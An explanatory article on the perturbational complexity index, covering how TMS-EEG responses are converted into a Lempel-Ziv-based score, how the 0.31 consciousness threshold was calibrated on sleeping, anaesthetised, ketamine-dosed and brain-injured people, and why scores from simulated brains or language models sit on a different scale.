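# The Perturbational Complexity Index: Calibrating a Measure of Consciousness on Humans and Extending It to Other Systems

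## The problem the index was designed to solve

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse applied to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, proposed it as a measure of consciousness that does not require a person to hear a question, understand it or move. Researchers later set a threshold of 0.31 using people who could say whether they had been conscious, then applied it to brain-injured patients who could not. Researchers have since applied versions of the index to rats, slices of brain tissue, simulated brains and artificial neural networks. How much a score means in any of these depends on what the index measures in people and on how anyone could check it.

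### Awake, responsive, conscious

Doctors usually check whether someone is conscious by asking them to do something, such as squeeze a hand, look up or say their name. A sensible response is very good evidence that the person is conscious, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they aren't, because responding takes hearing, language, memory, the will to answer and working muscles, and any of these can fail while the person is still conscious.

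Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012), in *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness*, define consciousness as subjective experience. They distinguish it from wakefulness, or arousal, in which the eyes open and the body alternates between sleep and waking, and from responsiveness, which is overt behaviour in reaction to the outside world. A person can be conscious without being awake or responsive, as in a vivid dream. Sanders and colleagues call this disconnected consciousness, because the dreamer does not experience the surroundings. The anaesthetic ketamine often produces a similar state, and people who wake from it describe dream-like episodes.

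An unresponsive patient under anaesthesia may still be aware of the room, and anaesthetists can test for this directly. They tie a tourniquet around one arm before injecting the drug that paralyses the muscles, so that the hand can still move, and then ask the patient to squeeze. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Many such patients may remember nothing afterwards, so asking them later would not settle whether they were aware. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008) add that some anaesthetics block working memory near the dose that causes unconsciousness, so a patient may fail to squeeze because she has already forgotten the request.

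The opposite case, wakefulness without awareness, is common in neurological wards. After a severe brain injury, a patient may fall into a coma, in which the eyes stay closed, sleep–wake cycles vanish and only reflexes remain. Coma seldom lasts beyond about four weeks. Some survivors then open their eyes, yawn, and sleep and wake again, but never do anything that looks purposeful. Jennett and Plum named this condition the vegetative state in 1972. *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (Laureys, Celesia and colleagues, 2010) proposed the name in its title, which many clinicians now prefer. The change was meant partly to avoid comparisons with vegetables. Laureys and colleagues chose "unresponsive" over "unaware" because an examiner can observe only the lack of response.

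Patients in a minimally conscious state show slight or fluctuating but definite signs of awareness. Clinicians label the state "minus" when the signs do not involve language, such as following a moving object with the eyes, and "plus" when the patient obeys a command or says an intelligible word. A patient has emerged from the minimally conscious state when they can use everyday objects properly or answer simple questions reliably. Locked-in syndrome can look much like these conditions, but the patient is conscious and almost wholly paralysed. The two locked-in patients whom Casali and colleagues tested could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

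Telling these patients apart at the bedside is hard. Laureys and colleagues cite studies from Texas and London that put misdiagnosis at around 40% among chronic patients referred for rehabilitation, and a later study that found a similar rate. Patients' alertness fluctuates, medication dulls it, and the injury may have destroyed their hearing or movement. Julia Tavalaro was conscious for more than six years in a hospital where staff called her "the vegetable", and she later wrote a memoir. Terry Wallis, who had been thought vegetative, began to speak 19 years after a car accident. His records showed that he had reached a minimally conscious state within the first year.

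One remedy is to look for a response to commands in brain activity. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi describe a clinically unresponsive woman whom researchers asked to imagine playing tennis or walking through her rooms, and whose cortex showed the same patterns of activity as those of healthy volunteers. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks of this kind with 353 adults at six centres, using brain scanners, scalp recordings or both. Of the 241 who followed no command at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed one in their brain activity, though the proportion ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. A little over half of those 60 already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state minus, so not all of them had been thought unconscious. The tasks also missed most of the other 112 participants, detecting a response in only 43 (38%)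 of them even though all 112 followed commands or spoke at the bedside.

A mental task can reveal that a patient is conscious but cannot rule it out, because the patient must hear, understand and remember the instructions and keep doing the task for minutes. The same limit would apply to anyone who is dreaming. Casali and colleagues wanted a test of the brain's condition that the person could take without doing anything. They mostly write of the "level of consciousness", but towards the end of the paper they write of the "capacity for consciousness". The second phrase fits the method better because it refers to whether a brain is in a state that can support experience at all, whatever the person is experiencing and whether or not they perceive their surroundings.

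### Why send a pulse

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltages that large groups of cortical neurons produce together. It tracks these voltages millisecond by millisecond but shows only roughly where they arise. An obvious way to measure consciousness would be to simply record this activity and find the feature that disappears when consciousness does.

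*Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* (Tononi and Massimini, 2008) describes how sleep poses a problem for several candidate markers of consciousness. People woken from deep non-rapid-eye-movement (non-REM) sleep early in the night often report nothing, yet in this stage cortical neurons fire on average about as much as in quiet wakefulness, and signals from the senses still reach the cortex. Fast "gamma" rhythms were once a favoured marker, but some studies found them as low in REM sleep, when vivid dreams occur, as in non-REM sleep, and they can be high under anaesthesia. Synchrony between distant regions increases in some frequency bands during non-REM sleep.

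A more general problem with only recording brain activity is that two regions whose activity rises and falls together may not affect each other, since a third source may be driving both. Neuroscientists call this kind of correlation functional connectivity. Effective connectivity is causal, meaning that activity in one region changes activity in another, and the straightforward way to find it is to disturb one region and record how the others respond.

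Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) makes this possible without surgery. A coil on the scalp delivers a one-to-two-tesla magnetic pulse lasting about a millisecond. *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake* explains that the rapid change in the field induces electric currents in the tissue underneath, which make the neurons there fire. The pulse reaches the cortex directly, so deafness or damaged sensory nerves do not interfere. In TMS-EEG, researchers pulse one spot many times, record EEG from the whole scalp and average the recordings. Averaging tends to cancel out signals the pulse did not cause, such as muscle activity or the brain's background activity.

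In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini and colleagues (2005) studied what happens to a signal in a sleeping brain. Volunteers lay in a reclining chair with their eyes closed and drifted from wakefulness into deep non-REM sleep. Meanwhile, a coil delivered magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps to prepare movement. Masking noise and other precautions kept the volunteers from noticing the pulses. During quiet wakefulness, the first response appeared under the coil about 15 milliseconds after the pulse, followed by a series of waves that travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. Tononi and Massimini later reported that fast oscillations of 20 to 35 cycles per second filled the first 100 milliseconds, slower ones lasted until about 300 milliseconds, and the activity crossed to the opposite hemisphere.

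In deep sleep, the first wave was twice as large as in waking, but all activity tied to the pulse had stopped by 150 milliseconds and never spread beyond the area under the coil. The sleeping cortex was therefore more excitable than the waking one by this measure, but it could no longer pass the disturbance on. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between an active state and a brief silent one, and the more active they have been, the more strongly they are pushed towards silence. Tononi and Massimini suggest that a pulse therefore triggers a local silence that stops its effects from spreading.

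The 2005 comparison alone cannot show that the loss of spread is related to consciousness, because much else changes when someone falls asleep. Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues (2010), in *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*, found a similar breakdown in volunteers given a sedative, so the effect is not peculiar to natural sleep. But they took unresponsiveness as the sign that consciousness was lost, which is the inference in question. Nieminen and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, avoided both problems by making comparisons within non-REM sleep. They pulsed the sleepers, woke them and asked whether they had been dreaming. Sleepers who reported no experience had shown a larger negative wave and a shorter response than sleepers who reported a dream, and the larger the wave, the fewer words the dream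 report contained. Some sleepers who reported no experience may have forgotten their dreams, but forgetting would tend to make the observed difference between the groups smaller.

### Integration and differentiation

The response to a pulse can spread widely even during sleep, so measuring how far it travels is not enough. Massimini and colleagues showed this in a second sleep experiment, published in 2007. They pulsed sleepers at high intensity over the middle of the parietal cortex, a region near the top of the head with heavy connections to many others. Each pulse set off a full slow wave of the kind that occurs in natural deep sleep, and the currents moved outwards, as Tononi and Massimini put it, "like an oil spot". But the response was much the same in every region and from one pulse to the next.

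Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another, so that a local pulse spreads. Differentiation is the degree to which the parts respond differently from one another and over time. In deep sleep, the response to the weak pulse lacked integration and the response to the strong pulse lacked differentiation. The response had both only in wakefulness. According to Casali and colleagues, earlier brain measures tracked one property or the other, such as how widely activity spreads or how unpredictable a signal is, which is one reason they did not work reliably in individual patients. For example, activity during a generalised epileptic seizure is extremely widespread and synchronous, but consciousness disappears.

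The pairing of integration and differentiation comes from reflection on experience. A person who looks at a kitchen sees one scene and cannot experience its left half separately from its right, which is integration. The scene is also one of an enormous number that the person might have seen, and it differs from each of them in many ways, which is differentiation. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman turned this into a proposal about the brain in 1994. Their "neural complexity" was the average amount of information that each subset of a system shares with the rest of it, and they expected it to be high in the waking cortex.

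Tononi then developed integrated information theory, which goes further and treats consciousness as a system's capacity to integrate information. In the version that Tononi and Massimini outline, a system has this capacity to the extent that it meets two conditions. It must have a large repertoire of possible states, so that being in one excludes many others. It must also not be divisible into causally independent parts, so that the whole generates information beyond what its parts generate separately. The resulting quantity is called phi. Calculating it exactly requires considering the states a system could enter and the ways of dividing it into parts. This is feasible for small artificial networks, but Tononi and Massimini call it "daunting" for a human brain.

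PCI borrows from integrated information theory the expectation that integration and differentiation must occur together, and the principle that one has to perturb a system to find out whether they do. It does not compute phi or strictly approximate it, but is based on a much simpler count of the distinct patterns in the brain's response to a pulse. Either the index or the theory could therefore be right without the other. Someone who rejects integrated information theory, including its denial of consciousness to ordinary digital computers, can still accept that complex responses accompany consciousness in human brains. Casali and colleagues claim only that the usefulness of PCI supports a link between consciousness and complexity. That claim is fair, but much weaker than the claim that consciousness *is* integrated information.

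### Calibrating an instrument

So the index rests on an observed association and, like other instruments, has to be calibrated. A firewood moisture meter, for example, has two pins that the user pushes into a log, and it converts the electrical resistance between them into a percentage of water. To learn which resistance goes with which percentage, the maker weighs sample logs, dries them in an oven and weighs them again. The lost weight is the ground truth, the independent evidence against which a measure is checked, and matching the readings to it is calibration. A threshold is the reading, perhaps 20%, above which the user counts a log as too wet to burn. Sensitivity is the share of wet logs that read above the threshold, and specificity is the share of dry logs that read below it. Moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. For a test of consciousness, sensitivity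 is the share of conscious people whom it classes as conscious, and specificity is the share of unconscious people whom it classes as unconscious. The tasks in Bodien and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of only 38% among patients who followed commands at the bedside, which the investigators accepted in order to avoid false positives. The substrate is the material and organisation of the thing being tested, such as pine or oak, a human cortex or a computer chip. A meter calibrated on pine can misread oak, which conducts differently at the same moisture. It will also display a percentage in a plaster wall, although nobody has checked what that percentage means there.

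## From a magnetic pulse to a number

Converting the brain's response to magnetic pulses into a PCI value takes several steps. Casali and colleagues average the recordings from 150 or more pulses, estimate from the average where in the cortex currents flowed, reduce that estimate to a table of zeros and ones, and count the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the table. Each step depends on chosen settings, so the threshold of 0.31 applies only to values computed with roughly the same settings.

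### Recording the response

The person lies still in a cap of 60 electrodes while the operator holds a figure-of-eight coil against their head. A navigation system shows, on a scan of the person's brain, where the pulse will land and how strong an electric field it will induce there. Casali and colleagues used fields of 80 to 160 volts per metre at the surface of the cortex. They gave about 200 pulses per session in their control measurements on waking volunteers and about 250 in the sleep experiments. The worked example in their paper averages the responses to 150 pulses.

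Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the procedure on brain-injured patients in Moscow. They left 2 to 2.3 seconds between pulses, so 200 pulses take about seven minutes. The coil clicks when it fires, and the brain responds to the sound, so they played masking noise through earplugs. They also watched the responses as they came in and moved the coil slightly if it was activating muscles or having little effect on the cortex.

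The raw recordings need cleaning because the pulse and the muscles produce voltages that can swamp those of the cortex. In the ketamine study *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, analysts cut out the recording from 2 milliseconds before each pulse to 5 milliseconds after it, discarded trials with abnormal traces and filled in bad electrodes by interpolation. They then removed eye blinks and muscle activity using independent component analysis, which separates a recording into the signals that mixed to produce it. Analysts make many of these decisions by eye, so it matters that the two people who analysed the data of Sinitsyn and colleagues did not know the patients' diagnoses.

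Averaging the cleaned trials leaves 60 voltage traces, one for each electrode. PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

### From the scalp to the activation matrix

Each scalp electrode picks up currents from a wide patch of cortex, so neighbouring electrodes record much the same thing even when the areas beneath them respond differently. Casali and colleagues therefore work with estimated currents in the cortex rather than voltages on the scalp. But countless arrangements of current inside the head would produce the same voltages at the 60 electrodes. The researchers model the head as three nested spheres to calculate the voltages that any given arrangement would produce. They then choose, after some weighting, the arrangement with the least current overall from those that fit the recording. This "minimum norm" rule tends to smear a sharply localised current over its surroundings.

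Current is estimated at thousands of points, called sources. Because every estimate comes from the same 60 electrodes, the values at neighbouring sources are largely redundant. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group, lists the need for 60 channels, source modelling and complex statistics as an obstacle to using PCI outside academic centres. PCI-ST, the faster variant, does not need source modelling but has its own scale.

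The cortex is always active, so some of the currents recorded after a pulse would have occurred without it. To find the ones that the pulse caused, Casali and colleagues use a bootstrap test to compare each source's activity with its own activity before the pulse. In the version described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?*, the investigators repeatedly drew random samples from the baseline, the recording made before the pulse, and noted the largest current in each sample. They set the cut-off at the level that only 1% of these maxima exceeded. A source received a 1 at each moment when its current was above the cut-off and a 0 otherwise. Because the cut-off is calculated from the baseline recording, the test doesn't assume that baseline currents follow a particular distribution.

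The result is the activation matrix, which has a row for each source and a column for each moment. Sinitsyn and colleagues kept 362.5 samples per second and used the period from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse, which gives about 106 columns. With 1,000 sources, the matrix would have about 106,000 entries.

Every current above the cut-off becomes a 1 in the matrix, whether it is just above the cut-off or ten times larger, so a response does not score higher merely because it is strong.

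### Counting patterns

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published their measure of complexity in 1976. It estimates the smallest number of different patterns needed to describe a sequence, an idea also used by programs that compress computer files. The method works on a single string of symbols, so the matrix must first be converted into one. Casali and colleagues sort the rows by how active each source was after the pulse. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), who use a related measure on EEG recorded without a pulse, lay the columns end to end, so the string runs through all the channels at one moment, then all the channels at the next.

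The count follows a simple rule. Going from left to right, mark off the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string, then start again from the next symbol. An earlier occurrence may overlap the stretch itself, so a run of zeros counts as a repeat of the zero before it. The string 0001101001000101 divides like this:

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

The first pattern is 0. The next two zeros repeat it, so the second pattern continues until the 1 makes it new, giving 001. The third is 10, because 1 has already occurred but 10 has not. The same reasoning gives 100 and 1000. The final 101 has occurred earlier, but the string ends there, so it counts as one more pattern. The Lempel-Ziv count, c, is therefore 6.

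The alternating string 0101010101010101 divides into three pieces, 0, 1 and the remaining 14 symbols, because every symbol after the second repeats the one two places to its left. Its count would still be 3 if the alternation continued for a million symbols.

A raw count is hard to compare between recordings, because it depends on how long the string is and on the proportion of ones. Long strings contain more patterns than short ones. A string that is nearly all zeros has less room for variety than one with equal numbers of each symbol. Casali and colleagues correct for both by dividing the count by the count expected of a random string with the same length and the same proportion of ones. For very long strings that expected count is L × H / log₂ L, where L is the number of entries in the matrix and H is the source entropy. The index is therefore

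PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Source entropy measures how unpredictable each symbol is to someone who knows only the proportion of ones, p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The source entropy of the matrix is 1 when half the entries are ones, about 0.47 when a tenth are, and 0 when all the entries are the same. If a fifth of the entries in a 106,000-entry matrix are ones, a random string with the same length and proportion of ones would contain roughly 4,600 patterns. A PCI of 0.31 would then correspond to about 1,400 patterns and a PCI of 0.51 to about 2,300.

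The formula gives inflated scores for short strings. The string 0001101001000101 has six ones among its 16 symbols, so H is about 0.95, and log₂ 16 is 4. Its score is 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.95), or about 1.57, although a random string is supposed to score 1. The alternating string has an H of 1 and scores 3 × 4 / 16, or 0.75, which is more than double the threshold for consciousness even though the string is about as repetitive as possible. If the alternation continues for 1,024 symbols, the score falls to 3 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.03.

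The expected count is accurate only for long strings. For 16 symbols with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the formula gives four patterns, but a random string will usually have more, and even a plainly repetitive one has two or three. As L increases, the scores of random strings approach 1 and those of repetitive strings approach 0. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* used the same normalisation on brain responses to sounds and, as a check, obtained a score of 1 for random strings with different proportions of ones.

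PCI uses Lempel and Ziv's 1976 algorithm. Their 1978 version compares each new stretch only with the stretches already marked off, not with the whole string so far. It finds seven patterns in both 0001101001000101 and the alternating string, so its count does not distinguish them at this length.

### Three responses from one sleeper

Casali and colleagues illustrate the index with one volunteer, tested awake and then in non-REM sleep early in the night. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse of 90 volts per metre set off a chain of responses in many areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. During sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief response near the coil, and PCI was 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre during sleep set off a slow wave that kept many regions active for a few hundred milliseconds, and PCI was 0.23. According to the study's protocol, the stronger pulse also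 went to a different place, the sensorimotor cortex at the midline instead of the premotor cortex. That difference hardly matters here, because the example is meant to show two very different responses receiving almost the same low score.

The large response scores low because, like the long alternating string, it is repetitive. Its matrix contains many ones, but groups of sources switch on together and stay on, so each column mostly repeats the previous column. More sources or more time would add entries but few new patterns.

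A local response scores low because the few ones in its matrix sit together. Casali and colleagues expect a low score because the activity covers only a small part of the matrix, but sparseness alone does not lower the score. A matrix with few ones also has a low source entropy, so the formula compares it with a random string that is equally sparse. For example, a string of 1,024 symbols with a single block of 64 ones in the middle of the zeros contains four patterns, has an entropy of about 0.34, and scores about 0.12. The same 64 ones scattered at random would score about 1 or higher. A local response resembles the block because a handful of neighbouring sources become active together for a short time.

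The two low scores reflect the failures of integration and differentiation that Massimini and colleagues found in sleeping brains. Waking responses score higher because the rows switch on and off at different moments and in different orders.

Casali and colleagues also calculated how PCI builds up as the response unfolds. Immediately after the pulse, it rose at a similar rate in every state. During sleep or anaesthesia it levelled off at around 100 milliseconds, whereas in waking volunteers it kept rising substantially. The rates of growth differed most between 50 and 150 milliseconds. Most of the difference between conscious and unconscious scores therefore arises after the first local reaction, when activity has had time to travel to other areas and back.

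### When there is no response

A string of 16 zeros contains two patterns, 0 and the remaining 15 zeros, but its entropy is 0. Since the formula divides by the entropy, the score of a brain that did not respond at all is undefined rather than 0.

A string that is almost all zeros is worse, because it has a score and the score is misleadingly high. A string of 1,024 symbols with a single 1 in the middle contains three patterns and has an entropy of about 0.011. Its score is about 2.6, higher than that of any other string in this section. Real matrices are much larger, but they have a similar problem. Even when a pulse has no effect, perhaps because the coil is in the wrong place, some entries will cross the cut-off by chance, and the resulting score could make a patient appear highly conscious. If these entries were scattered independently, the matrix would resemble a sparse random string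 and score about 1, far higher than any waking person. Chance activity in neighbouring sources is correlated, so the actual score would be lower, by an amount that can't be known in advance.

For this reason, the index requires a minimum response. Casali and colleagues write that PCI can be reliably calculated only if the pulse evokes a significant response. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to 0 whenever the source entropy is 0.08 or lower. This threshold corresponds to an error rate of 1%, because a matrix in which 1% of the entries are ones has an entropy of about 0.081. A response therefore receives a score from the formula only if it fills more of the matrix than a 1% error rate would fill by chance.

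A PCI of 0 therefore means that the pulse evoked no measurable response, and it isn't on the same scale as a value like 0.21. The cortex may be unable to respond, or the pulse may have been too weak or hit damaged tissue. Sinitsyn and colleagues note that pulsing a lesion directly evokes no measurable response, so they aimed at intact areas well away from any injury. Casali and colleagues also avoided lesions visible on scans, and warn that the index may be inaccurate when the pulse hits damaged cortex. Telling an unresponsive cortex from a badly aimed pulse matters most for patients who score 0 wherever the coil is placed, who come up again in the discussion of unresponsive patients.

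### What fixes the scale

In the toy strings, the same pattern scored 0.75 or 0.03 depending on its length. In a real recording, the length depends on the time window, the sampling rate and the number of sources, and other settings determine which entries become ones. The table lists the main settings and the likely effect of changing them.

| Choice | Setting | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
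| Time window | First 300 ms (Casali and colleagues); 8–300 ms (Sinitsyn and colleagues); 15–300 ms (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?*) | Stopping at 100 ms would lose much of the difference between waking and sleep. Running long past the response would add empty columns. |
| Sampling rate | 362.5 per second (Sinitsyn and colleagues) | Faster sampling adds columns that nearly repeat their neighbours, which tends to lower the score. |
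| Number of sources | Thousands (Casali and colleagues) | A finer grid adds rows that nearly repeat their neighbours, which also tends to lower the score. |
| Statistical cut-off | 99th percentile of baseline maxima (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?*) | A looser cut-off lets in chance activity, which compresses badly. A stricter one removes weaker parts of the response. |
| Entropy floor | 0.08 (Sinitsyn and colleagues) | A higher floor would turn more weak responses into zeros. |
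| Pulse strength | 80–160 V/m (Casali and colleagues); at least 120 V/m (Sinitsyn and colleagues) | A weak pulse may evoke no significant response. |
| Number of pulses | About 150–250 (Casali and colleagues) | Fewer pulses leave more noise in the average, so less of the response passes the test. |

Casali and colleagues varied the strength of the pulse between 80 and 160 volts per metre in waking volunteers, along with the area they targeted, and found no significant effect of either on PCI. Strength probably has little effect because the matrix records only whether a source's response passes the cut-off, not by how much, though the pulse must still be strong enough to evoke a response. Other settings can matter more. Doubling the number of sources, for example, nearly doubles the expected count in the formula, but it may hardly change the number of patterns actually present, because the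 extra sources are estimated from the same 60 electrodes.

PCI values can still be compared if they are measured and calculated in the same way, just as temperatures can be compared on any shared scale. Sinitsyn and colleagues wanted to apply the existing threshold of 0.31 to their own patients, so they used the same analysis and the same makes of amplifier and stimulator as the earlier work. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reported PCI values within the previously published range for volunteers both on the psychedelic drug psilocybin and on a placebo.

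Using the same formula does not by itself put results on the same scale, however. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience, offers a public notebook, *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, that shows the calculation step by step, but it starts from cortical currents that the user has already estimated. To get those currents, the user must choose the pulse settings, the cleaning method, the head model and the number of sources. The cognitive-load study, for instance, used a standard template brain as its head model.

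These choices are harder for systems with no scalp to record from. Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, calculated PCI for a simulated brain with 68 regions, so their matrix has 68 rows, while a matrix from a human recording has thousands. Applying the steps to a language model also requires deciding what to treat as a source, a baseline and a pulse. A score of 0.31 from either system is a different measurement from 0.31 in a person, whether or not the system could be conscious.

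## Setting the threshold on people who could report

Healthy volunteers are the natural choice for calibrating PCI because they can report that they are awake and, after sleep or anaesthesia, whether they remember experiencing anything. The threshold of 0.31 came from three studies published between 2013 and 2016 by overlapping teams in Milan, Liège and Wisconsin.

### Thirty-two healthy volunteers

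Casali and colleagues analysed 152 sessions from 32 healthy people. Eight stayed awake throughout and contributed 72 sessions, in which the researchers varied the place and strength of the pulse. The other 24 formed four groups of six. One group fell into deep non-REM sleep, and the others received midazolam (a sedative), propofol (an intravenous anaesthetic) or xenon (an anaesthetic gas). The researchers also recorded these 24 people awake to compare two states of the same brain. The sleep and midazolam recordings came from earlier experiments, including those of Massimini and colleagues and of Ferrarelli and colleagues.

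| State | People | PCI range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking | 1 | 0.46 | – |
| Falling asleep (stage 1) | 1 | 0.39 | – |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |

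Every waking session scored at least 0.44, and every session in deep sleep or full anaesthesia scored 0.31 or lower. The waking scores did not depend on which hemisphere received the pulse or whether the volunteers had their eyes open.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.44 matters more than the difference between the averages. Many brain measures differ on average between waking and anaesthesia but overlap so much that a single reading is little help in judging one person's state. Casali and colleagues mention the bispectral index, a commercial monitor of anaesthetic depth, which varies widely between people and between drugs. In their own data, any one session from a waking or fully anaesthetised volunteer would have been enough to identify the volunteer's state.

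The sessions that scored inside the gap came from people who were partly sedated or falling asleep. The six propofol volunteers were also recorded at a lower dose, when they responded only if someone called their name loudly or repeatedly, or prodded them gently. Their scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.42. One volunteer, who was recorded in every stage of sleep, scored 0.39 while falling asleep. The index therefore seems to fall gradually as people become less alert, so a yes-or-no threshold has to be set somewhere along that decline.

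Casali and colleagues say the level of consciousness "was known" in both groups of recordings, but they knew only the volunteers' stage of sleep and how they behaved. They counted sleepers as unconscious after more than five minutes in the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. They counted volunteers given a drug as unconscious once they stopped responding to mild prodding or shaking, a level at which some people would still react to pain. The definition did not take into account what the volunteers remembered afterwards. So, except for the single dreamer, every healthy volunteer who scored high could respond and every one who scored low could not, and an index of responsiveness would have produced almost the same table.

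The researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for further tests in dreaming and under ketamine. They marked 0.31 on their graphs as the highest unconscious score and 0.44 as the lowest waking score, but did not propose a cut-off between them. They had also discarded control sessions with muscle artefacts or a weak signal, so the gap between the two scores applies to clean recordings.

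### Conscious but unresponsive

Disconnected consciousness, as in dreaming or under ketamine, is the decisive test of whether PCI tracks consciousness or responsiveness, because the two go together in almost every other case. PCI should be high in dreamers if it tracks consciousness and low if it tracks responsiveness. The distinction also matters in practice, since an index that was low in everyone who fails to respond would add nothing to the bedside examination.

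In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to propofol, xenon or ketamine, six to each drug. While the volunteers were awake, the researchers gave 150 to 200 pulses over the premotor cortex in half of them and over the parietal cortex in the other half. They then increased the drug until the volunteers no longer responded to anything the examiner did, which is the bottom of the Ramsay sedation scale, and repeated the pulses with the same settings. A few minutes after the volunteers began to respond again, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

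| Drug | Mean PCI awake (range) | Mean PCI unresponsive (range) | Reports on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | No experience in any of the six |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | No experience recalled; one had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

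All 18 volunteers were equally unresponsive, but only the 12 who remembered nothing, all given propofol or xenon, had low scores. The two drugs lowered scores in the two ways described earlier for sleep. Under propofol, the response stayed near the coil and covered about a third as much of the activation matrix as in waking. Under xenon, a large slow wave spread uniformly over the whole cortex. Under ketamine, distant areas became active one after another, much as they do in waking.

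Ordinary EEG would have been a worse guide to who was dreaming. Slow-wave activity, which is typical of deep sleep, rose under all three drugs, though much less under ketamine (about 3 large slow waves a minute, against 13 under propofol and 24 under xenon). Sarasso and colleagues also point out that two other candidate markers of consciousness don't distinguish ketamine from propofol. The two drugs equally suppress the P3b, a late electrical response to sounds, and both reduce communication from the front of the cortex to the back. These markers may reflect attention or contact with the surroundings, which dreamers lack.

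Xenon's scores are evidence against the view that ketamine scores high because of its chemistry and not because of the dreams. Xenon shares ketamine's best-known action, blocking the NMDA receptors through which neurons excite one another, yet it gave the lowest scores in the study. Sarasso and colleagues think xenon affects complexity through a further action, opening potassium channels that make neurons less likely to fire. Propofol strengthens inhibition between neurons.

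Another version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that PCI might measure how chemically aroused the cortex is, and that such arousal might usually accompany experience without being the same thing. Acetylcholine, which helps keep the cortex active, is high in REM sleep and rises under ketamine. Comparing REM sleep or ketamine with deep anaesthesia cannot rule this out, because both arousal and experience differ between these states. Comparing people within one stage of sleep, as Nieminen and colleagues did, comes closer to doing so, since the stage stays the same while the presence of a dream varies.

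Measures that use no pulse also group ketamine with waking. *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness* (Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues, 2019) measured how steeply EEG power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall was steeper under xenon and propofol than in waking, but about the same overall under ketamine, and the measure correlated closely with PCI. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* reports a similar correlation between PCI and a deep-learning index of awareness, at 0.87 in sleep and 0.89 under anaesthesia. These results make it less likely that the ketamine scores are an artefact of the Lempel-Ziv count. They do not provide a new source of ground truth, because agreement between two measures cannot show that the volunteers' reports were right. The 2019 study also used the same three drugs as the 2015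 study, involved many of the same researchers, and probably included many of the same volunteers.

### One hundred and fifty people and one cut-off

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) brought these conditions together and derived the threshold in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. Their benchmark population included 102 healthy people and 48 people with brain injuries who could communicate. All 150 could say, either at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious.

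The definitions changed from 2013, and unresponsiveness alone was no longer enough to count a person as unconscious. A person counted as conscious if they could report their experience at the time, as awake people can, or if they described an experience after a period of unresponsiveness, as the dreamers and the ketamine volunteers did. A person counted as unconscious only if they had been unresponsive and reported no experience on waking. Eighteen people in non-REM sleep and six under midazolam met this definition, along with volunteers under xenon and propofol.

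Including 48 people with brain injuries who could report their experience tested whether damage to the cortex lowers PCI in someone who is fully conscious. If it did, a threshold derived only from healthy brains could misclassify the people it was meant to help. All 48 scored on the conscious side of the threshold.

The two samples almost certainly overlap. The papers share most of their researchers and use the same drugs, and both include exactly six volunteers under midazolam, whose recordings Casali and colleagues had taken from Ferrarelli's 2010 experiment. The word "independently" in the title of the 2016 paper seems to refer to the volunteers' reports, which provide a check that doesn't depend on PCI or a clinical diagnosis. It doesn't mean that new researchers repeated the work on new people. The benchmark extends the 2013 results with better labels and shouldn't count as a separate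 confirmation of them.

Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off using receiver operating characteristic analysis, which calculates a test's sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. The threshold that classified the most people in the benchmark population correctly was 0.31, with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

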